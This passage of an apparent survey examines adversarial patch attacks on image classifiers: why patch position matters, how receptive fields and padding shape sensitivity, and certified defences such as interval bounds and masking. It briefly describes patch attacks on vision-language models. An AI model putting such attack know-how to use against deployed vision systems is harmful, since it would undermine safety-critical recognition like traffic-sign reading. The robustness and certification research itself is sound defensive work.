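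*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. It divided images into a 7 × 7 grid, masked one cell at a time and measured how much the meaning of the model's answer changed. Different models were sensitive to different cells of the same image, so a sensitivity map made on one model may be a poor guide to another. Masking also measures only the effect of hiding a region. *InfraQR* (2026) used a similar probe on models for infrared images, testing a neutral patch at 16 places along the border before optimising its content. This can find a weak spot on the border, but it doesn't compare the border with the centre.

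### Why attacks and verification can rank positions differently

A patch position can be hard to verify and still be safe. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by at least 0.5 for every filling of a central patch, but relaxation errors lower the verifier's bound by 0.8. The bound is then −0.3, so the verifier has to split unstable neurons even though no attack can succeed. Now suppose a corner patch on the same image leaves every neuron stable, and its worst filling puts the correct class 0.1 behind. The verifier finds that filling immediately, and an attacker can find it too, so the corner is vulnerable even though it is easier to analyse than the centre.

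The experiments also examine different parts of the perturbation region. A ready-made patch is only one way to fill the patch area, and a 50 × 50 colour patch has 7,500 values an attacker could change. An optimised attack needs to find only one harmful filling, even if such fillings are too few to change the coverage ratio much.

On GTSRB, Björklund and colleagues found outer patches easier to analyse than inner ones, yet Rao and colleagues could make an ordinary network misclassify almost every sign without touching the centre. The networks were different and Rao and colleagues used larger patches, so this is not a direct test. Still, quick analysis of outer patches is not evidence that they are harmless.

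## Is the cause the centre of the image or the object in it?

Patches at the centre of an image may affect the network more because the object is usually there, or because the network's architecture gives central pixels more influence whatever they show. Both explanations predict the same result when the object is in the middle. If the object is moved, the sensitive region should move with it under the first explanation and stay at the centre under the second.

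Image content can also affect the result through training. A network trained on images with objects in the middle may have learned large weights there. Shifting the object in a test image doesn't change those weights, and by the half-width rule only the weights determine how wide a patch makes a first-layer neuron's range. A fully connected network could therefore have more unstable neurons for a central patch even when the digit is elsewhere.

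### How centred are the objects?

Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels and centred by its centre of mass in the 28 × 28 image. This leaves a black border about four pixels wide, so a patch placed exactly in the corner covers mostly border. The table compares the part of each patch that falls inside the box with the under-approximation results from the original algorithm.

| Patch | Pixels | Pixels inside the digit's box | Result |
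|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, centre | 9 | 9 | reached the target |
| 4 × 4, centre | 16 | 16 | missed the target |
| 6 × 6, corner | 36 | 4 | reached the target |
| 7 × 7, corner | 49 | 9 (3 × 3) | reached the target |
| 8 × 7, corner | 56 | 12 (4 × 3) | missed the target |

Measured by total area, the limit was about three to six times as high in the corner as at the centre. When only the area inside the box is counted, the limit was almost the same in both positions, between 9 and 16 pixels at the centre and between 9 and 12 in the corner.

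The random fillings show a similar pattern. The 16 × 15 and 16 × 16 corner patches contain 132 and 144 pixels of the box. Counting only these pixels reduces the ratio between corner and centre from about 2–2.6 to 1.1–1.4.

This fits the content explanation well, but the evidence is one image, and the box can be a pixel or two off centre. Few digits have ink in the corners of their box, so 9 pixels there probably matter less than 9 in the middle. The box is roughly centred in the frame, so a rule based on distance from the frame's centre might fit about as well.

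Photographs have a similar bias. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) measured where the labelled objects lie in ImageNet's validation images. Most were centred near the middle and very few in the corners. On average, an object's bounding box covered about half of the image. A square, centred box of that size would leave a margin of 33 pixels on each side of a 224 × 224 photograph. A 25 × 25 patch in the corner would miss the box, and only about 12% of a 50 × 50 patch would overlap it.

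*On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (2015) found that the centres of prominent objects roughly follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The strength of this centre bias varies between datasets. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) found that zooming in on the middle of an image gave higher accuracy than zooming in on the worst other point. The gap was about 1 to 5 percentage points on ImageNet and two of its variants, but about 25 on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, and about 23 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses. A result about central patches on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

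### Shuffling the pixels

For fully connected networks, a short argument rules out architecture as the cause. Choose one random rearrangement of the 784 pixel positions and apply it to every training and test image. The digits now look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network can learn them exactly as well as before:

1. A first-layer neuron computes Σwᵢxᵢ + b. Rearranging the pixels and the weights in the same way leaves this sum unchanged.
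2. The initial weights are independent random draws from the same distribution, so the rearranged weights were just as likely as the original ones.
3. The gradient of the training loss for weight wᵢ is δxᵢ, where δ is the same for all of the neuron's weights. Each update therefore depends on the pixel's value and not on its position, and the two networks remain rearranged copies of each other throughout training.

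If the rearrangement swaps the middle of the image with a corner, the sensitive region moves to that corner. A fully connected network has no built-in centre, so any central effect must come from the data. This applies to the MNIST network and to the fully connected networks that Björklund and colleagues trained on traffic signs and house numbers. They varied only the brightness and hue of the training images, which left the signs and digits in the middle.

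### Weights that training never changes

Some edge pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so xᵢ is always 0 for these pixels, and so is the gradient δxᵢ. The weights on them therefore keep their random initial values.

A corner patch can therefore affect the network even where no digit ever appeared. Suppose the initial weights are uniform between −1/28 and 1/28, a common choice for 784 inputs. Their average absolute value is 1/56, so a 7 × 7 patch over untrained weights gives a typical neuron a half-width sum of about 0.44, enough to make the neuron unstable if its value at the centre of the box is close to zero. A random filling usually shifts the pre-activation much less, with a root-mean-square shift of about 0.08 relative to a black patch, because positive and negative weights largely cancel.

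Two common training choices change this picture:

- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even without a gradient. This can be slow: a decay of 0.001% per step leaves 74% of a weight after 30,000 steps.
- Many programs shift the pixel values so that their average is zero. Black then becomes a negative number, and the gradient is no longer zero. Pixels that are always black all have the same value, so their weights in a given neuron receive identical updates and drift in the same direction. A patch over them could then have a larger effect, because the changes add up instead of cancelling.

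### The receptive field of one neuron

The shuffling argument fails for convolutional networks, because the output of their small windows depends on which pixels are neighbours. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. If a network with three layers of three-pixel windows processes a row of pixels, a neuron in the last layer has a receptive field of seven pixels. These pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the neuron, so the middle pixel has seven times as many as the pixel at either end.

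Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this pattern approaches a Gaussian as the number of layers grows. They call the region with a noticeable influence the effective receptive field. For n layers of k × k windows with equal weights, the standard deviation of the pattern is √(n(k² − 1)/12). For 20 layers of 3 × 3 windows, that is about 3.7 pixels, although the full receptive field is 41 pixels wide.

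This result is about the centre of one neuron's receptive field, not the centre of the image. For a neuron near the upper-left corner, the Gaussian of pixel influence is centred near that corner. The prediction combines neurons from all over the image, and their Gaussians add up to nearly equal influence for every pixel far from the border.

Near the border, the sum falls because there are no neurons beyond the edge. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured the effective receptive field of the middle position in the last layer of ResNet-50 and found a standard deviation of about 62 to 65 pixels (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*). That layer has 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 image. If all 49 had the same Gaussian and equal weight, a pixel in the corner would have roughly 30% of the influence of a pixel in the middle. This estimate is rough, but it shows that architecture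 alone could create a noticeable central effect.

### Padding and the number of paths

The size of the border effect depends on padding, the extra pixels, usually zeros, that many networks add around the edge before each convolution. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, explain this with a single layer of 3 × 3 windows. A pixel far from the edge lies in nine windows. A corner pixel lies in one window without padding, in four with a one-pixel border and in nine with a two-pixel border. Most networks use just enough padding to keep the image the same size, which for 3 × 3 windows means a one-pixel border.

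The differences grow with depth. After three such layers with one-pixel padding, an interior pixel has 27 × 27 = 729 paths to the output and a corner pixel has 13 × 13 = 169, or 23% as many. Alsallakh and colleagues mapped these counts for VGG-19, a 19-layer network. Without padding, large parts of the image had few paths. With zero padding, only the periphery had fewer paths, and this difference disappeared when the padding mirrored the edge pixels or copied pixels from the opposite side of the image.

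The convolutional network of Björklund and colleagues is an extreme case. Its layer sizes go from 32 to 30, 15, 12, 6, 4 and 2 pixels across, which implies that it has no padding. Counting paths through these layers, and ignoring the number of filters, gives the following totals:

| Location | Paths from a 4 × 4 patch |
|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 19,044 |
| Ten pixels to the left of the centre | 6,624 |
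| Corner | 144 |

The central patch has 132 times as many paths as the corner patch. The difference in influence is probably much smaller, because positive and negative weights partly cancel. In Luo and colleagues' analysis of random weights, the variance of the gradient is proportional to the number of paths, so the gradient's typical size grows with the square root of that number. The central patch would then have about 11 times as much influence as the corner patch.

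Even so, path counts can't fully explain the traffic-sign and house-number results. Björklund and colleagues used the same design for CIFAR-10 but reported a strong effect of position only for the other two datasets. The path counts are identical in all three cases, so the difference must come from the images.

However, Gu and colleagues compared two networks trained alike and found that patch attacks favoured the centre on ResNet18 but not on the transformer DeiT-tiny. The data alone cannot explain that difference. Architecture evidently affects how much the location of the objects matters, though the cause could be the transformer's attention rather than the number of paths.

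### Strides and blind spots

Networks often shrink the image by moving their windows two pixels at a time, and this step, called the stride, can make the border effect uneven. Alsallakh and colleagues found that in ResNets with 224 × 224 images, the windows use the zero padding only at the top and left. Pixels at the bottom and right then have fewer paths, so the four corners are not equivalent. An image size of 225 × 225 removes the imbalance, and retraining ResNet-50 at that size raised its accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. Testing only one corner of a convolutional network's input image could therefore give a misleading result.

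Padding can also create weak spots unrelated to the centre of the image. Alsallakh and colleagues studied a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when it lay in a certain horizontal band. Shifting the image up or down made the light detectable again. They traced the band to artefacts that zero padding produced in the deeper layers.

Kim and colleagues found that even neighbouring pixels can differ in influence. When windows of odd width move two pixels at a time, some pixels fall in more windows than others. With 3 × 3 windows, a pixel can lie in one, two or four of them, which produces a checkerboard of stronger and weaker influence. In ResNets, this pattern remained visible in the average influence of each pixel on the final output.

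The checkerboard matters most for attacks on single pixels. For one such layer, moving a 4 × 4 patch by a pixel doesn't change its mix of strong and weak pixels, as long as it stays away from the border. For a 3 × 3 patch, the number of windows each pixel falls in, summed over the patch, varies between 16 and 25 depending on its position. Several layers with strides can produce coarser patterns, which even a larger patch might not average out.

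### Moving the object

Most experiments that move the object measure accuracy, not the effect of a patch. They are still relevant, because a network that did not use the edge of the image could not recognise an object there.

Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, resized them and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images, in either the centre or the top right corner. The table gives the accuracy at both positions, with the centre first.

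| Object size in a 224 × 224 image | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, more data augmentation | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 8.7% / 7.0% | 13.2% / 4.5% | 7.2% / 5.6% |
| 84 × 84 | 28.4% / 27.4% | 33.3% / 20.0% | 28.6% / 25.5% |
| 112 × 112 | 46.6% / 46.6% | 45.1% / 36.4% | 46.4% / 47.9% |

Size mattered far more than position. ResNet-50 with basic training and ViT-Base, a vision transformer, lost at most about three percentage points in the corner. The other ResNet-50 lost between 9 and 13 points. Both ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their training.

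Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, found a much larger loss. They shifted 100 photographs so that the object touched the border, and the part of the photograph that left one side reappeared on the other. ResNet-50's accuracy was 72.1% on the ordinary ImageNet test and 5% on the shifted photographs. Training on shifted images raised accuracy on the shifted photographs to 61%, and padding with pixels from the opposite side instead of zeros raised it to 65%. Either change removed most of the loss, which suggests that the loss requires both centred training images and zero padding.

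However, the test favours the padding change, because convolutions with wrapped padding process a wrapped image almost exactly as they process the original, only shifted. The drop to 5% is also hard to reconcile with the small losses that Fatima and colleagues measured. Szabó and Horváth used 100 photographs from only ten classes and shifted them by hand, so the larger experiment by Fatima and colleagues is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

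In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) removed position bias from the training data by pasting small CIFAR-10 images onto a plain canvas at random grid positions, so that the object appeared equally often in every cell. With zero padding, the usual kind, average accuracy stayed between 79.7% and 82.9% for every grid size and canvas colour. Without padding, on a white canvas, it fell from 82.1% on a 3 × 3 grid to 24.9% on a 13 × 13 grid. Accuracy fell most near the border, but it also fell in the middle. Because the training positions were balanced, this loss must come from the architecture.

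Convolutional networks can also learn where objects usually lie. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) found that about 2% of the filters in three common networks respond distinctively to the padded border. These filters' responses give later layers information about how far a feature is from the edge. When the researchers changed the padding for only these filters in ResNet-50, the average confidence in some classes shifted by up to about 10%. But of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 got a different class.

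### A traffic sign among unrelated images

Björklund and colleagues moved the object and measured the effect of patches directly. They arranged one traffic sign and three unrelated CIFAR-10 images two by two and trained a convolutional network to classify the sign, which appeared in a random quadrant. For the evaluation, they always put the sign in the top left. For each patch in a grid covering the picture, they estimated the share of fillings that left the sign correctly classified.

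Every sensitive patch position was in the same quadrant of the image as the sign. If the sign's location made no difference, a sensitive patch would fall in that quadrant about a quarter of the time. With one such patch in each of ten pictures, all ten would do so about once in a million trials. In roughly a fifth of cases, however, no tested patch changed the prediction.

They also used 20 new pictures to compare their method with three standard tools for finding the pixels that support a prediction. When they used running time as a secondary measure of importance, the result was close to that of SHAP, the best of the three tools. This suggests that the difficulty of the analysis also tends to depend on where the sign is in the image.

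The experiment shows that the sensitive region doesn't have to be at the centre of the image. It also fits the finding that the most effective positions in PatchMap were mostly on the object. But it can't rule out that the network's architecture creates a bias towards central pixels. All four quadrants are equally far from the centre, so such a bias would not favour one over another. It could only shift the sensitive region towards the centre of the image within the sign's quadrant.

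The random placement also did not train the network to favour one quadrant. A network trained only on centred signs might behave differently when the sign is off-centre. Björklund and colleagues did not report the number of unstable neurons for this test.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test could place MNIST digits on a larger black canvas, for example 56 × 56 pixels, and vary the training positions, the architecture and the test position independently. One group of networks would train on centred digits and another on digits in all positions. In the second group, digits that cross one edge should reappear at the opposite edge, because otherwise pixels near the middle would still contain ink more often than pixels near the border.

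The test images would show the digit in the upper-left quadrant, with a 4 × 4 patch either on the digit or in the middle of the canvas, which is now blank. Each comparison isolates one cause:

- **Learned position:** A fully connected network has no built-in centre. If the blank middle causes more unstable neurons after training on centred digits but not after training on all positions, the cause is where the digits lay during training.
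- **The object itself:** A convolutional network with wrapped padding that averages its last layer over all positions has almost no way to learn a preferred place. If patches on the digit have more effect in this network, the cause is the digit.
- **Architecture:** Replacing the wrapped padding with zero padding, or removing it, while keeping the balanced training positions would show how much the border effect adds.

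For each patch, the experimenter should count the unstable neurons with the same bounding method, measure the share of random fillings that change the prediction, and optimise a new attack for that position. A plain grey square would control for the effect of hiding the digit. Networks trained on centred digits will probably misclassify many of the moved digits, so the count of unstable neurons would be the most useful result for those networks. This count needs no splitting, so the test could cover hundreds of images and several networks of each kind.

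## How can a network be proved robust to a patch that may appear anywhere?

A proof against a patch that may appear anywhere has to hold at every position, because an attacker can choose the position where the network is weakest. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as a minimum over all positions and all pixel values the patch could have. An image counts as safe only if no choice of position and pixel values changes its class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a method can prove safe.

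A network can be vulnerable on every image even if the attack's success rate, averaged over patch positions, is low. A 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions on an MNIST image. Suppose an attack works at exactly one of them on each test image. An attacker who picks a position at random succeeds 0.17% of the time, but one who can search all the positions succeeds on every image.

A proof for a corner patch covers only images that differ from the original in that corner. A proof for the centre isn't enough, even on a dataset where central patches are usually the hardest to analyse, because a particular image may be most vulnerable elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues treat an attacker limited to the corners as the weak case, but even this attacker defeated two defences that try to suppress a patch in ImageNet photographs before the network classifies them. Once the attack took the defence into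 account, accuracy with 42 × 42 patches fell from 78% to 14% for one defence and from 56% to 13% for the other.

### Checking every position with interval bounds

The perturbation region is a union of boxes, one for each position, so Chiang and colleagues analyse one box at a time:

1. They pass the box for one position through the network with interval bound propagation. This gives a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each other class.
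2. They repeat this for every position and keep the lowest bound for each class.
3. If none of these bounds is negative, no patch of that size can change the prediction.

A 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10 requires 784 sets of bounds per image, one for each position, and a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 photograph requires 37,249. Chiang and colleagues found this much computation manageable when testing on small images, but thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

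Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to make the lower bounds on the margins as high as possible. Training takes more computation because it goes through every image many times. To save time, they computed the bounds at only a few positions per training image. For each class, at most one position determines the minimum, so at most ten positions matter on a dataset with ten classes. One version of the method picks positions at random. Another trains a second network to predict the bound at each position and favours positions with low predictions.

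The table gives the results for 5 × 5 patches, with training time in GPU hours.

| Positions per training image | MNIST, certified | MNIST, hours | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.4% | 8.4 | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 10, guided | 53.1% | 2.6 | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 10, random | 49.6% | 0.3 | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 1, random | 24.1% | 0.4 | 6.1% | 0.6 |

Sampling affects only the training, and the certified accuracies still come from checking every position. Sampling also saved enough time to train a larger CIFAR-10 network, which reached 30.3%. Training that network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days.

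Certified accuracy fell quickly as the patch grew. For the largest networks, it was 91.6% on MNIST with a 2 × 2 patch, 69.4% with a 4 × 4 patch and 59.7% with a 5 × 5 patch. On CIFAR-10, it was 50.8%, 36.9% and 30.3%. These results date from 2020, and other methods have since done much better.

Loose bounds explain only a small part of these losses. With 5 × 5 patches on MNIST, the trained networks had 66.1% accuracy under attack and 62.0% certified accuracy. The true worst-case accuracy must lie between the two, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 29.1% and 24.9%. The training itself reduced accuracy much more. The large CIFAR-10 network classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly, whereas the same design can reach about 89%.

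Chiang and colleagues also tried merging neighbouring positions after the first layer, replacing the intervals from each block of 16 positions with wider intervals that contained them all. On MNIST this shortened training by about a third. Certified accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.9% for 2 × 2 patches and from 59.7% to 38.3% for 5 × 5 patches. The merged intervals are evidently much looser when the patch is large.

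### Reusing a proof at another position

Patches at different positions can lead to similar intervals in the later layers of a network, so one proof can sometimes cover many positions. Proof sharing uses a template, which is a box of neuron values at some layer for which the verifier has already proved that the network outputs the correct class. For each new position, the verifier computes intervals up to that layer. If they all lie inside the template, it can skip the remaining layers; otherwise it continues as usual. This saves time without weakening the guarantee.

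*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* builds its templates from L-infinity perturbations. The procedure finds the largest ε for which the verifier can prove the image safe, takes the resulting box at the chosen layer, and widens it as long as the proof still holds.

Reuse saves the most time when the match comes in an early layer. In a network with seven layers that each take equally long to verify, a match after layer 2 saves five sevenths of the work, and a match after layer 6 saves one seventh. If 80% of positions matched and matching took no time, verification would be about 2.3 times as fast with matches after layer 2 and 1.1 times as fast with matches after layer 6.

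Unstable neurons make early matches difficult, because a template that covers many positions has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable for any of them. Suppose each position makes ten of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. The template needs only ten unstable neurons if they are always the same ten, but if each position affects a different ten, 20 positions make the whole layer unstable, and the template's bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything. The first layer of a fully connected network seems especially prone to this, because moving the patch changes which weights enter the half-width sum.

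The study measures this overlap by counting jointly stable neurons, those that are stable for at least a chosen share of the positions. The researchers tested networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, using six training methods and 100 images per network. They placed 2 × 2 patches at 729 positions on MNIST and 1,024 on CIFAR-10. (Only 961 positions lie fully inside a 32 × 32 image, so the CIFAR-10 figure may include patches that run over the edge.)

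The template rarely matched in the early layers, where joint stability is usually low, and matched more often in later ones. CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or adversarial training had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers but very few matches there. Joint stability is important for reuse but doesn't guarantee it, because a neuron can be active at every patch position while its interval extends beyond the template's. On MNIST, two networks trained for certified robustness allowed some reuse even in the first layer.

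The study's timings are for changes to scattered pixels, not for patches. Templates at fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks but slowed it by up to 14% on networks with few matches. When the layers were chosen after 200 trial queries per image, verification was on average 1.13 times as fast as with the fixed layers. The patch results followed similar trends, so the gains for patches probably also depend heavily on the network.

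### Treating the position as a variable

Nakagawa and colleagues avoid going through the positions one by one. They divide the image into groups of pixels that don't overlap and let the attacker choose k of them. Let x\*⁽ᵍ⁾ be the original pixels in group g and x⁽ᵍ⁾ the changed ones. The attack must satisfy

‖x⁽ᵍ⁾ − x\*⁽ᵍ⁾‖₂ ≤ εG⁽ᵍ⁾ for every group g,

where ‖·‖₂ is the straight-line (L2) distance, and G⁽ᵍ⁾ is 1 for the k chosen groups and 0 for the others.

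These on/off variables make the problem slow to solve. The Group-Lasso relaxation removes them and limits only the sum of the changes:

Σ_g ‖x⁽ᵍ⁾ − x\*⁽ᵍ⁾‖₂ ≤ kε.

Any attack on k groups meets this condition, because it changes each of them by at most ε. A proof for the relaxed region therefore covers every choice of groups. The relaxed region also contains images with small changes spread over the whole picture, which no patch could produce. Still, for k = 1, it is the smallest convex region that contains the attacks on every group, if we ignore the limits on pixel values at black and white.

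Nakagawa and colleagues used 50 MNIST images, shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to measure the effect of removing the on/off variables. The bound on the wrong class's lead over the correct class was on average 0.34% higher with Group-Lasso than with the on/off variables. It was 20.76% higher when only the total L2 change to the image was limited, and 92.82% higher when every group could change at once. Solving the problem took about 0.06 seconds instead of 23.

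The 0.34% gap is measured against a version of the problem that treats only the patch's position exactly. Both versions relax the neurons in the same way, so the gap doesn't measure the distance to the network's true worst case. A 5 × 5 image also has room for only a handful of four-pixel groups, so this is an easy test of a method meant to handle many positions.

The highest verification rate was on full-size MNIST images, with an adversarially trained network that had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. With k = 1 and ε = 0.10, Group-Lasso proved for 91 of 100 images that the attacker could not change the prediction to one specified wrong class. Three standard methods proved this for 70%, 47% and 2% of images.

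This result covers much weaker attacks than an arbitrary patch. With ε = 0.10, the attacker can change one pixel by 0.10 or all four pixels of a group by 0.05 each. An arbitrary 2 × 2 patch could turn four black pixels white, which is an L2 change of 2.

The groups are also fixed in place. If they are 2 × 2 squares, only 196 of the 729 positions of a 2 × 2 patch coincide with a group. At the other positions the patch overlaps two or four groups, so a proof for k = 1 doesn't cover it, but a proof for k = 4 would. Nakagawa and colleagues also tried k = 10, and Group-Lasso still verified 80% of images on the same network. The ten groups need not touch, so this is closer to several small stickers than to one patch. Checking every choice of ten groups out of 196 would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ separate proofs, so the method saves far more work here than it does for a single patch.

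The comparison with the standard methods is probably not like for like. Those methods allow changes across the whole image, so they may have been proving safety over a larger region. The method that reached 70% is exact in principle, so unless that method ran out of time, no sound method could have verified more images over the same region.

On an ordinarily trained network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, two of the standard methods verified 84% of images, while Group-Lasso verified only 69%. If the standard methods' region did contain all the group attacks, then at least 84% of the images were safe from those attacks, and Group-Lasso failed to verify many safe images, presumably because its relaxation of the neurons was too loose.

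### Masking regions and comparing predictions

Masking defences hide parts of the image and check whether the prediction stays the same. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes an early example, Minority Reports, which placed a mask at every location and treated inconsistent predictions as a sign of an attack. PatchCleanser's own defence also recovers the correct class.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 32 × 32 images and 5 × 5 patches. They used 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart, so that at least one mask covers any possible patch completely. The defence then works as follows:

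1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every second mask in turn. If the prediction never changes, it returns that prediction.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority class.

To certify a clean image, the defender classifies it under all 630 pairs of masks and all 36 single masks. If all 666 predictions are correct, the defence will return the correct class no matter what patch an attacker adds.

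At least one mask, M, hides the patch completely. With M applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the prediction is correct and stays correct under any second mask. A mask that gives a wrong class fails step 2, because adding M hides the patch and restores the correct class. If the majority prediction is wrong, the prediction under M differs from it and passes step 2. The defence therefore always returns the correct class.

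This argument doesn't require bounding neurons or counting unstable ones, so it works for a network of any size or design. However, the guarantee applies to the classifier only when it is used with the masks. It also assumes a known maximum patch size, and a larger patch requires larger masks or more of them. Here each mask hides more than three times as many pixels as the patch, and the classifier must still classify the image correctly with two masks applied at once.

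### Current certified accuracy

In double masking, the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single round of masking, so the number of predictions grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It arranges the masks so that at least k of them cover each possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. This method can still need more predictions than double masking. For a patch covering 2% of a photograph, its formula gives 1,176 masks, each requiring one prediction, while double masking with 36 masks requires 666 predictions.

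The table compares certified accuracy for patches at any position. The figures for interval bounds come from Chiang and colleagues, and the others from Lyu and colleagues. Levine and Feizi's method takes a vote among predictions that each use only a small part of the image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 30.3% | – |
| Levine and Feizi | 56.2% | 14.0% |
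| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 89.1% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 96.4% | 75.5% |

Part of the progress comes from better networks, since the masking defences used large pretrained models. On ImageNet, the vision transformer classified 83.9% of clean images correctly with PatchCleanser and 84.8% without it.

The CertMask figures may not represent the same guarantee. Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems in the extended version of their paper about how many masks are needed and which patches they cover, but none proves that the returned class cannot change. CertMask returns the unanimous class if there is one, otherwise a class that appears exactly k times, and otherwise the majority class.

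This rule can fail even if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every mask. Suppose there are 36 masks, k = 1, and only one mask hides the patch. The patch might produce the same wrong class under 34 of the other masks and leave the correct class under the last one. The correct class then appears twice, no class appears exactly once, and the defence returns the wrong class. PatchCleanser's second round rules out such cases, so its 62.1% is the safer figure for guaranteed recovery on ImageNet.

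A single round of masking can still detect attacks. If the clean image keeps its class under every mask, any patch that changes the unmasked prediction makes it disagree with the prediction under the mask that hides the patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser and similar defences can recover the correct class from an attacked image but can't certify that image, because its predictions no longer all agree. This is a problem in operation because a defender doesn't know whether an incoming image already contains a patch.

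MRCert solves this by using up to four masks, which lowers certified accuracy somewhat. The table compares it on ImageNet with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The last column gives the share of images for which the defence can certify both the clean image and every patched version.

| Defence | Patch | Clean image certified | Patched versions also certified |
|---|---|---|---|
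| PatchCURE | 16 × 16 | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 × 16 | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 32 | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 × 32 | 39.5% | 15.6% |

### Central masks on traffic signs

Position matters for masking defences too. Saxena and colleagues measured how often a normally trained convolutional network misclassified German traffic signs under a single mask. The error rate was about 3% with masks at the border and 50% to 59% with the four masks over the centre, which can hide the digits that distinguish speed limits of 30, 50 and 80.

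A certificate requires all 666 predictions to be correct, so these few central masks prevented certification of almost every image. PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images with this network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. With the smaller network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. The masks add no misleading content, so the failures come from hiding the symbol, which is near the middle of the image in this dataset.

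Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the central ones. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for the ResNet-50. The defended ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

The training also helped against actual patches placed at random positions. With the normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser was slightly less accurate than no defence, at 74.6% compared with 76.6%. With the new training, it reached 85.7%. The attacks targeted the classifier without its masks, so an attacker who took the defence into account might do more damage. Such an attacker still could not change the result on any image with a certificate.
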